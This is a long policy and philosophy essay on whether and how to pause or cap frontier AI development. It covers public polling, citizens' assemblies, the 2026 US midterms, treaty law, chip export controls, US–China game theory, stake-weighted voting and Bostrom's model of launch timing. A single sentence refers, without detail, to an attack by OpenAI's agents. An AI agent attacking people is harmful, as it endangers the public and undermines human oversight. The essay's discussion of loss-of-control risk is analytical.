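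None of these pollsters asked about delays to medical advances, which may be the most serious drawback of a pause. In the 2025 survey, 83 per cent thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, and 58 per cent thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Many of the same people supported a pause. They might feel differently if pollsters told them that the pause would delay a treatment for their own child's leukaemia by three years, or that going ahead carried a 1 per cent chance of killing her along with everyone else. A useful poll would mention both possibilities.

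### What people think after hearing evidence

People answer a poll question in a few seconds, but in a deliberative exercise, such as a citizens' assembly, they hear evidence first, and their opinions can change a lot. In 2019 researchers from Stanford brought more than 500 American voters together in Texas for a long weekend. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 per cent to 40.

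Deliberations about AI have mostly dealt with narrower questions. In October 2023, Stanford and Meta ran an online deliberation with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed how chatbots should give advice and how human they should seem, and on the whole their opinion of AI improved somewhat. Meta funded the deliberation, and the agenda did not include whether the company should build more powerful models.

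Other groups considered a broader subject but were much smaller. Eleven members of the British public followed the events around the government's AI safety summit in November 2023, and recommended a global body to govern AI. Early in 2024, 60 Belgians chosen by lot spent three weekends preparing advice on AI for the European Union. In each round of the Global Dialogues, run by a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 people around the world give their views on AI and can vote on each other's answers. But participants hear little from experts, so the exercise is closer to a poll than to a citizens' assembly.

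Two citizens' juries in England in 2019 came closest to weighing a medical benefit against a worry about AI. The 36 jurors chose between accurate systems that nobody could explain and less accurate ones that came with explanations. Most preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but for hiring and criminal justice they gave explanations at least as much weight as accuracy. So people who are uneasy about opaque AI may accept it if it saves patients, and a pause would probably lose some support if voters thought it would delay cures. However, the jurors were considering mistakes about individual patients, not a disaster that could kill everyone.

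None of these groups voted on a pause or a cap on training compute. After months of listening to scientists, the residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, accepted genetic research that had frightened the city. But Americans who know more about AI's abilities seem warier of it than those who know less. It's therefore hard to guess whether a well-informed public would be more or less wary of AI.

### From an opinion to permission

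If a woman tells a pollster that hip replacements are a good idea, a surgeon who reads her answer still has no right to operate on her, because she has given an opinion and not permission. People who answer polls about AI have also given only opinions. They answer freely, but nobody tells them that their answers will authorise anything, so they have little reason to be as careful as they would be with a contract. Most also lack the information that valid consent requires. Only 24 per cent of those in the 2025 survey scored highly on knowledge of what AI could already do.

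Respondents also cannot consent for each other. If the survey was accurate, the 16 per cent who were happy for companies to build superhuman AI represent more than 40 million American adults. The majority may be entitled to outvote them, but only because majority rule is a fair way to settle disagreements even when the losers don't agree to the result.

Polls are much better at showing that consent is missing than that it exists, because a person can fail to agree to something without being well informed about it. If 30 per cent of Americans think nobody should ever build superhuman AI, a company can't plausibly claim that the public has accepted the risk, but nor can a legislator use the same poll to claim that the other 70 per cent have accepted a ban. Surveys therefore do more to rebut companies' claims of public support than to prove public support for any restriction.

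Wanting slower progress is also different from approving a particular law. The Sanders–Casar bill, which would stop work on large models until a new department was ready to license them, resembles the option that 30 per cent chose in the Quinnipiac poll. Whether it would win a vote against no new law depends on the 47 per cent who preferred to slow down. If half of them joined the 30 per cent in voting for the bill and everyone else voted against it, it would win with about 54 per cent. If only a third did, it would lose with about 46 per cent. Quinnipiac didn't ask them how they would vote on the bill, and few are likely to have had a view on a threshold of 10^25 operations or on prison terms of up to 20 years.

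Many people would rather leave such details to others. In the 2025 survey, respondents most often wanted scientific organisations and government regulators to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI; technology companies came fourth. Gallup found that 97 per cent wanted rules for AI safety and security. Fifty-four per cent thought the government should write them, 53 per cent thought companies should write them together, and 16 per cent would let each company write its own.

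Much of the affected public apparently wants to hand over the decision, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that public must decide. One could reply that choosing who decides is itself a way of deciding, as when a patient lets her doctor pick the drug. That's a good reply if people agree on who should decide, but Fox News found little agreement on who should regulate AI, and Gallup's respondents split almost evenly between the government and the companies.

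Even so, public opinion matters to a restriction's legitimacy. If the amount of risk a society should take depends on what its members value, a large majority that holds across pollsters is better evidence of those values than a senator's guess. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center) found that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities in both parties. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 77 per cent of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address the issue. A legislature may have good reasons to resist, but it owes those voters an explanation. Public support also makes a law seem more legitimate.

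### What voters decided in November

Voters in an election know that their answers count, unlike people answering a poll. On 3 November 2026 Americans elected a new House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, and the Democrats won control of both. Defenders of representative government would say that the new Congress is entitled to restrict AI even if nobody voted with AI in mind, because an election authorises people to make decisions without voters approving each one beforehand. It is more doubtful that the Democrats have a mandate to restrict AI, which would require that voters chose them partly for that purpose.

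Voters did have some choice. Five weeks before the election, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71 per cent of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI. It also found that 42 per cent thought the Democrats would handle AI better, against 29 per cent for the Republicans. Ortutay and Sanders noted that data centres had become a prominent issue in several major races. People in the industry funded both sides. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards, while Brockman of OpenAI helped to fund a rival group that opposes strict state laws. These donors would probably not have spent so much if they had expected every candidate to vote the same way.

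But AI probably decided few votes. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The attack by OpenAI's agents that summer may have made AI more important to voters. But even in late September, the Democrats had a bigger lead on health care, at 55 per cent to 31, than on AI, and a similar one on the cost of living, so their victory is easy to explain without AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well.

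A small group can still swing a close race. Suppose a candidate won 51 to 49, and 6 of the 100 voters cared mainly about AI. If 5 of those 6 voted for her, she would have lost 46 to 48 without that group. She could truthfully say that AI had won her the election, even though the other 94 voters cared mainly about other issues.

The choice was also vague. "Stricter guardrails" could mean anything from an annual audit to a permanent ban on superintelligence, and voters had less than six weeks to learn about the Sanders–Casar bill. President Trump, who opposes slowing AI down, wasn't on the ballot. He can veto any bill the new Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. The midterms fell short of the well-informed election on AI risk that Häggström wanted.

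A referendum would be a clearer test, because people would vote on the text of a law. The United States has no national referendum, but about half the states let citizens put laws on the ballot. In Oregon, panels of about 20 randomly selected voters have studied several such measures and written a page of findings on each for the official voters' pamphlet. A state could do the same with a cap on training compute, giving the panel time to hear from AI companies, safety researchers and patients. But the cap could also protect or harm people outside the state, who would have no vote.

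## Restrictions on countries that have not agreed

Congress could cap AI training in the United States, but it couldn't order a laboratory in Hangzhou to stop. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, a company elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country. But some countries won't want to join, and international law gives them a right to refuse that companies don't have against their own governments.

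### What a treaty can bind

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it. Article 35 requires that consent to an obligation be express and in writing. If the United States and China signed a ban on superintelligence, France could go on trying to build it without breaking their treaty.

Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state joined because of an unlawful threat or use of force. Some developing countries wanted economic pressure to count as well, but the conference that wrote the Convention only condemned it in a separate declaration. A country that joined an AI ban to escape ruinous sanctions would therefore be bound by the ban.

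Customary international law comes from what states generally do and accept as law, and it can bind a state that has signed no treaty. In 1941 arbitrators held Canada responsible for smelter fumes that had damaged farms in the United States, on the principle that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury in another. The same principle might cover a dangerous AI training run. But the arbitrators required clear and convincing evidence of injury, and nobody can provide that for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

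The UN Security Council can also bind states that have not agreed to a particular rule, because every UN member has promised to carry out the Council's decisions. In April 2004 its 15 members unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. India, which had no vote, objected that it would not accept laws prescribed from outside. A defender of the resolution could answer that India had consented in advance by joining the UN, much as Locke thought citizens consent once and are then bound by the majority.

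A similar Security Council resolution could require every country to forbid training above some threshold. However, any of the five permanent members could veto it, and they include the United States and China, which have nearly all the frontier companies. The Council could therefore impose a cap on countries with no such companies, such as Malawi, but not on the United States or China, where a cap would matter most.

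Export controls and sanctions don't need the target's agreement, and international law mostly tolerates them. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua had not broken the customary rule against intervening in other states, but that laying mines in its harbours was unlawful. Force is lawful only in self-defence or with the UN Security Council's permission. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 because it feared that Iraq would build a bomb, the Council condemned the attack unanimously. A government that bombed a foreign data centre would have to show a much more imminent danger than the one Israel feared.

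### An unequal bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, shows that states will sometimes agree to very unequal terms. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. All other members accept inspections and promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate disarmament in good faith, though all five still have nuclear weapons.

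Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, despite its unequal terms. A country without nuclear weapons is much safer if its neighbours don't have them either, so the treaty could be worth signing even on bad terms. An AI treaty that froze development at today's level would also divide the world into countries that have frontier models and countries that are not allowed to build them. But frontier models can write software and help diagnose diseases, whereas nuclear weapons do little except deter and destroy, so countries without frontier models would probably want guaranteed access to other countries' models before they signed.

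India called the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory and never joined. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries began to coordinate their export controls, which restricted India without its consent. In 2008 the suppliers made an exception for India, although it had still not joined the treaty. A country that is important enough may be able to wait until others give up restricting it.

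Members can also leave the treaty with three months' notice if they decide that extraordinary events have endangered their supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons. A country that left an AI treaty might need much less time, since it could already have the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger and write that rebuilding might take a decade or more if members dismantled their chips and chip factories. Their proposal lets members keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI.

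A treaty that nobody could leave would prevent this, but fewer governments would sign it. It would also let one government commit its successors, and people who are now children, to a rule that might last for decades.

### What a ban would demand of countries outside it

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, want a coalition led by the United States and China to forbid any training run above 10^24 operations. This limit is a tenth of the Sanders–Casar threshold, and low enough to have stopped DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

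To enforce this, the coalition would have to know where the chips are, so nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half its top speed, an H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one.

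Better algorithms would weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, about 5 chips could do in one year what 16 do now, and about 2 could do it in two years. The proposal therefore also forbids some research. Inspectors would interview the researchers, who probably number in the tens of thousands at most.

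These rules would bind the coalition's members. The coalition would start by refusing to export AI chips and chipmaking machines to other countries, and by stopping smugglers. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, the coalition would turn to diplomacy and sanctions, and could then use "other means" to disrupt the work. That phrase is broad enough to cover sabotage or an air strike.

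Countries that joined the coalition could get security and access to AI infrastructure. Whether this is an offer or a threat depends on what a country is entitled to if it refuses. Kenya has no right to make Nvidia sell it chips, but the coalition's rules would stop Nvidia from selling to Kenya even if it were willing. If large clusters of unmonitored chips endanger everyone, Kenya isn't entitled to one, and the coalition is offering it benefits without asking it to give up anything it had a right to. If they don't, the coalition is threatening to block purchases Kenya is entitled to make from a willing seller.

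An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. Scher and colleagues defend the small membership on the grounds that it would let the council change the rules quickly, and they expect to add other states that have power over AI development. Their defence is reasonable, since a treaty that needed 190 governments to approve each change might never keep up with the technology. But the arrangement would let two governments, with about a fifth of the world's people between them, decide how much AI the rest of the world may build.

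### Chips that need several governments' approval

*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), from a series commissioned by Britain's research agency ARIA, explores how to build consent into the hardware. Each AI chip would come with a second processor, called a guarantee processor, inside a tamper-resistant casing. The guarantee processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been used for and stop the chip from doing anything the rules forbade. In one version, the rules could change only if several designated parties approved.

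The parties would first have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock itself if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors would watch the factories and test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested 1 in 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 fakes. That is too low to rely on alone, so the scheme has several other layers of checks.

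Aarne and Petrie see the veto as an advantage because any new rule then has the consent of all major stakeholders. This improves on a coalition that refuses to sell chips. China could accept a global cap more easily if Washington couldn't tighten it alone. They discuss requiring a supermajority instead, which would stop one party from blocking a new rule but would let the others overrule a great power.

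A veto over changes gives a large advantage to whoever likes the existing rules. Aarne and Petrie would have each update expire after a limited time, with a baseline set of rules to fall back on. Any approver can then refuse to agree to anything else, which keeps a ban in place if the baseline is strict and prevents one if it is lenient. The most important agreement is therefore the first, when the parties write the baseline.

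The word "major" also leaves out most of the world. Aarne and Petrie point out that countries outside the two blocs could trust the hardware as long as they trusted the blocs not to collude. But the blocs could harm these countries openly, by reserving large training runs for themselves and selling everyone else chips that block them. Every party with a veto would have consented to this. No one would have asked the companies that own the chips, or the people living inside each bloc, for their consent either.

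### Washington, Beijing and the rest

Negotiations between governments have not come close to such an agreement. When Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, he also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on Chinese access to data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he warned a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, but also thought that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation.

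The phrase "Cold War" comes from a commentary in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The Chinese text appeared the next day in Beijing Daily as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026). It accepts that fast progress in AI has brought safety risks and a danger of losing control, which it calls problems for all of humanity. It objects to the order of Amodei's plan, which would hold China back first and then negotiate a joint slowdown from a position of strength. The commentary concludes that pacing is pointless if it excludes China.

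This is a fair description of the plan, even if the newspaper has its own reasons for attacking it. Amodei could reply that a country can slow down safely if it has a large lead but not if it is about to be overtaken. But a lead that makes slowing down safer for Americans also gives China a reason to speed up.

The Chinese government's own response was milder. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun complained of fear-mongering and "vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

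Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. Neither accepted any limit on development. On 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi called for cooperation on safety. He also wanted industries to adopt AI more widely.

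On 8 December a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, did not say yes or no, as Zhang Han (2026) reported in *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？*. She supported talks at the UN, a global framework with broad consensus, and better measures against loss of control. China has therefore neither consented to a slowdown nor ruled one out, whereas Trump's words in Shenzhen come close to ruling one out.

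Much less is known about what countries without a frontier company want, partly because they are seldom asked. Two days before Trump spoke in Shenzhen, the Chinese official who chaired the preparatory meetings said members had reached "an important consensus" on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). Given what Trump then said, that consensus can't have included binding limits. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, had taken part in none of seven prominent international initiatives on governing AI. The UN has since created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI that are open to all its members, but neither can restrict anybody.

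### The chip rule of 19 November

On the day of Trump's speech, an American rule took effect that restricts Chinese AI without China's agreement. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been remotely using Nvidia chips in other countries. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access completely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

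If that is right, the rule is already a form of pacing, though only for one side. It also affects countries that have no part in the rivalry. A data centre in Malaysia may have bought its chips lawfully and found a willing Chinese customer, but whether it can serve that customer now depends on officials in Washington, whom Malaysians did not elect.

The strongest defence of the rule is that the United States has the right to decide what happens to American technology, especially if a rival's army might use it. That would justify the rule as a security measure, but it is a poor argument for the rule as protection against dangerous AI in general. If a frontier model might escape human control, slowing down Moonshot while American companies carry on removes only part of the danger.

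The Montreal Protocol restricted outsiders more fairly than the US chip rule does. From 1990 its members stopped importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, which gave those countries a reason to sign. But a country could escape the ban by following the same rules as everyone else, and poorer members got extra time and, later, money to comply. Every UN member eventually joined. China can't escape the chip rule by slowing its own AI development, because the United States hasn't offered that bargain. ABC News reported in September that Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society, wondered what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington restricts China's computing power.

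### A stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang argue that it is a stag hunt. In Rousseau's story, hunters can catch a stag if they all keep to their posts, but each is tempted to chase a passing hare if he suspects that the others will.

In the tables below, 4 is a country's best outcome and 1 is its worst. The first number in each pair is for the United States and the second for China.

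**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

**Stag hunt**

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States gets 4 instead of 3 by racing if China holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if China races. It should therefore race even if it fully trusts China to hold back, and only a penalty can change that. In the stag hunt, each country does best by matching the other. If both believe the other will hold back, neither has a reason to race. Landemore and Tang therefore want a witness that both sides trust.

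In Carlsmith's invented numbers, the risk of extinction is 10 per cent if both countries hold back and 60 per cent if only the rival rushes. If all that matters is survival, these numbers describe a stag hunt. Suppose a country thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will hold back. Its risk is 50 per cent if it rushes and 60 − 50*p* per cent if it doesn't, so it should hold back when *p* is above 0.2, even if it thinks its rival will probably rush.

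However, leaders also care about winning. The same race becomes a prisoner's dilemma for a leader who would accept another 40 percentage points of extinction risk to get superintelligence first. Few people would accept that much, but a leader who thinks rushing raises the risk only from 1 per cent to 2 has to accept just one more percentage point. The type of game therefore depends largely on how dangerous leaders believe AI to be, and better evidence of the danger could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

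Racing is the best reply to a racing rival in both tables, so a country's choice to race against one can't show which table applies. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September that other companies' models would develop even if he slacked off. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he concluded (translated by Irene Zhang, 2026, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He seems to regret the race, which suggests a stag hunt, but he doesn't say whether he would stop if everyone else did. He also said that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

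A more informative case would be a government that has good reason to think its rival has stopped. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned them but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme, which looks like a prisoner's dilemma. But Ken Alibek, one of the programme's senior scientists, later recalled believing that the Americans also had a secret programme until he visited their former sites in 1991. If the leaders in Moscow believed this too, it was a stag hunt that failed because nobody they trusted could confirm that the Americans had stopped.

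Another test is whether a government will let others inspect its laboratories. In a stag hunt, it should want to prove that it is holding back, because its rival will then hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, it wants to see inside its rival's laboratories while keeping its own closed. Neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to let the other inspect its frontier companies. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins also suggests that he ranks winning above joint restraint. If so, trust would not be enough to produce a joint slowdown even if Xi preferred one, because he would expect the United States to race and would race too.

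A penalty can partly replace trust. In the prisoner's dilemma, if an enforceable treaty deducted two points from a country that raced while its rival held back, the country's score would fall from 4 to 2, below the 3 it could get by holding back. Each government might therefore willingly agree to a penalty on both, for the same reason that two companies might want a binding cap.

### Whether a government can consent for its people

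A state's signature on such a treaty doesn't clearly carry the consent of its people. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), argue that the consent of states isn't enough to make an international institution legitimate. Many governments don't represent their people and so can't consent for them. Weak states may also have little real choice about joining.

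Buchanan and Keohane think worldwide democracy is out of reach, so they propose instead that an institution should keep the consent of democratic governments, avoid serious violations of human rights, do more good than the feasible alternatives, and stick to its own stated goals and procedures. It should also be open enough for outsiders to check whether it does this, since people often disagree about the facts.

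A ban run by the United States and China might pass the test of doing more good than the alternative, if that alternative was an unrestrained race. It would have more trouble with the other tests. India, Brazil and most of Europe would have no vote on the Executive Council at first, and might withdraw their consent if the council ignored them. Much of the evidence that a country was cheating would come from spies, and governments rarely publish what their spies find. People in other countries would therefore have to trust two foreign governments that the restriction was still necessary.

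Eva Erman and Markus Furendal raise a similar concern about AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022). They object that people often judge the governance of AI only by its results. In their view, political legitimacy also requires at least a minimum of democracy in how decisions are made, and much of the existing global governance of AI lacks it. By this standard, a council of two countries could prevent a catastrophe and still have no right to impose restrictions on others.

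Even a democracy's consent can be a poor guide to what its people want. In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block it. The 17 smallest states elect that many senators and have about 7 per cent of the country's population. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can usually cancel it just as easily.

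A government's refusal to accept a limit is no better evidence of whether its people consent than its signature would be. Most Chinese citizens have had no more say over whether their country slows down than they had over the American chip rule. This weakens the Chinese government's claim to speak for 1.4 billion people when it rejects a limit, but it doesn't give the US government a right to speak for them. Any restriction would still burden those people, so other countries that restrict China to prevent a danger to everyone owe them a reason they could accept. That reason is hard to give while the restricting countries leave their own companies free to create the same danger.

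## Judging a restriction when developers and the public disagree

Even within one country, a restriction on AI can set a few people with a lot to lose against many people with less to lose. Suppose a country votes on whether to freeze the training of frontier AI models for one year. The voters are 10,000 developers, a million patients whom a new AI system might help to cure, and 100 million other people. A person's stake is how much the freeze could change their life, for better or worse, relative to an ordinary voter, whose stake is set at 1.

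| Group | People | Stake of each | In favour of the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 10,000 | 100 | 30% |
| Patients | 1,000,000 | 50 | 40% |
| Others | 100,000,000 | 1 | 65% |

If only the developers vote, the freeze loses, with 30 per cent in favour. If everyone has one vote, it wins with 64.7 per cent. Weighting each vote by the voter's stake raises the patients' share of the voting power from 1 to 33 per cent, and the freeze still wins, with 56.5 per cent. If each patient's stake is 150 instead of 50, support drops to 49.9 per cent and the freeze loses, even though no voter has changed their opinion.

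The developers hardly affect the weighted result, because there are so few of them. With the patients' stake at 50, each developer would need a stake of 5,000 to defeat the freeze. So once everyone has a vote, how the country treats its patients matters much more than how it treats its AI companies.

### Bound by a freeze or affected by it

A law against training frontier models binds everyone in the country, including the great majority who would never have trained one. The all-subjected principle therefore doesn't limit the vote to developers, even though they are the only people the freeze would stop. Laws against murder also bind everyone, and nobody thinks only would-be murderers should vote on them. The developers could reply that murder laws protect and restrain everybody about equally, while the freeze takes away the work of a few. That is a good reason to give them a hearing and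 an appeal, but not to let them decide alone.

The principle can also apply to foreigners. The political philosopher Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so foreigners should have a say in them. If a country enforced its freeze by threatening foreign companies, the engineers at those companies would have a similar claim to a say, but the farmer in Malawi would still have none.

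The all-affected principle would include the farmer, but it is hard to know whom to exclude. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who may vote. He concluded that everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome should have a vote, which could mean giving virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything. That seems absurd for a city's parking rules but fairly sensible for a technology that might kill everyone. Applied to the freeze, the rule would add about eight billion foreigners to the 101 million voters.

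Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2021), in *Why the all-affected principle is groundless*, reject three common reasons for giving a vote to everyone a decision affects: that votes protect people's interests, let them govern themselves, and increase welfare. The freeze shows one weakness of the first reason. A single vote among 101 million does almost nothing to protect a patient, who would be much safer with a legal right to an exemption for medical research. If so, the people a decision affects may be entitled to something, but not necessarily to a vote.

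It is also unclear whether a freeze harms patients or merely leaves them to be harmed by their disease. Bengtson (2021), in *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry*, asks whether people who benefit from a decision have the same claim to a say in it as those it makes worse off. A man who parks a lorry across a road to stop an ambulance harms the person waiting for it, even though the heart attack kills her. A freeze is more like the lorry than like a refusal to fund research, because it uses force to stop people who might be about to help. Supporters of the freeze would answer that the development it stops could be disastrous for everyone.

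### Who sets the weights

Brighouse and Fleurbaey, a philosopher and an economist, argued in 2010 that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. They support equal votes in ordinary elections, where citizens' stakes are roughly equal. They also think strong feelings alone don't justify extra power, so a voter who merely detests AI companies would get no more weight than one who doesn't. Angell and Huseby prefer to base a person's weight only on how much the decision at hand affects her, so a patient with 50 votes on the freeze would lose none of her votes on taxes.

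Marmor (2005) argues in *Authority, Equality and Democracy* that fairness requires distributing political power equally, which favours deciding by headcount. Equal votes are also more practical because nobody has to measure one person's life against another's.

Stakes are harder to measure than they look. Suppose they are measured in expected years of life, and the freeze gives each patient a 5 per cent chance of missing a cure that would have given her 40 more years. On average she loses two years. Suppose the freeze also lowers everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. An ordinary voter with 40 years left gains about two weeks, so the patient's stake is about 50 times his. If the freeze lowers the risk by only 1 in 3,000, her stake is about 150 times his, which is above the tipping point of 148, and the freeze loses.

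Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe precisely enough to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 3,000. An official who wanted the freeze could choose the higher figure, and one who didn't could choose the lower. Either could defend the choice, which would in effect decide the vote in advance. Stake weighting is supposed to settle a disagreement about whether AI is dangerous enough to restrict, but the weights depend on how dangerous AI is.

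Voters could instead set their own weights. In quadratic voting, everyone gets the same number of points to divide among several questions, and casting *n* votes on one question uses *n*² points. A person with 100 points could cast 10 votes on the freeze and none on anything else. If every developer and patient did this and everyone else cast one vote, the freeze would win with 62.7 per cent. But these weights measure how strongly people feel, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey think isn't enough. Cohen and Suzor (2024) add in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that quadratic voting doesn't restrain a majority that strongly opposes treating others fairly.

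### Reasons that developers could accept

Some philosophers would consider the reasons for the freeze before its popularity. Under public justification, a rule must rest on reasons that the people it binds could reasonably accept, whether or not they do. This rules out some popular laws. If legislators froze AI training only because voters enjoyed seeing billionaires lose money, the developers could reasonably reject the freeze even though 64.7 per cent of the country supported it.

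Preventing mass deaths is a much better reason, and almost every developer accepts that it would justify a freeze if the danger were real. But experts disagree about whether AI could kill everyone, and John Rawls thought that arguments about basic political questions should rely on values that citizens share and on scientific conclusions that aren't controversial. A strict reader of Rawls might therefore conclude that the danger can't justify the freeze. But the same reader would have to ignore any new danger until the experts agreed about it, and by then it could be too late to act.

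The philosopher Gerald Gaus proposed a more demanding test, under which a rule is justified only if each reasonable person has enough reason, by their own standards, to prefer it to having no rule on the matter. A developer who has studied the evidence carefully and thinks frontier AI is safe would prefer no rule, so the freeze would fail. The test gives a veto back to thoughtful developers, and it would also give one to any thoughtful patient.

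Gaus's test is too strict for this case. It requires the freeze to be acceptable to the developers but doesn't require the training run to be acceptable to the people it endangers, because the test applies only to rules. It seems more sensible to use a less demanding version, which would require the government to give reasons and evidence that a fair-minded developer would take seriously, even if he weighed them differently.

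### People who cannot wait

Patients have a stronger case against a freeze on AI development than the companies do. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent all those deaths, delaying it by a year could result in about three-quarters as many deaths as the Second World War.

Bostrom (2026) develops this argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He rejects the usual comparison of developing superintelligence to Russian roulette and compares it instead to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the length and quality of the lives of people alive now.

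In his simplest model, the average person lives another 40 years without superintelligence. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, so people would live another 1,400 years or so on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once and otherwise succeeds, launching now gives people longer lives on average than never launching when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40. This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

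Hardly anyone has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Let *m* be the yearly death rate before the launch, *n* the rate after a successful one, and *r* the rate at which research lowers the risk. From his equations, waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk has fallen to

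*x* = (*m* − *n*) / (*m* + *r*)

Bostrom sets *m* at 1 in 40 and *n* at 1 in 1,400. If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a risk of about 19 per cent. At 20 per cent, another year of research lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, four-fifths of whom would have survived an immediate launch, so the gain and the loss are almost equal. The best delay is about eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent and a little over nine years if it starts at 50 per cent. If it starts at 5 per cent, the best choice is not to delay.

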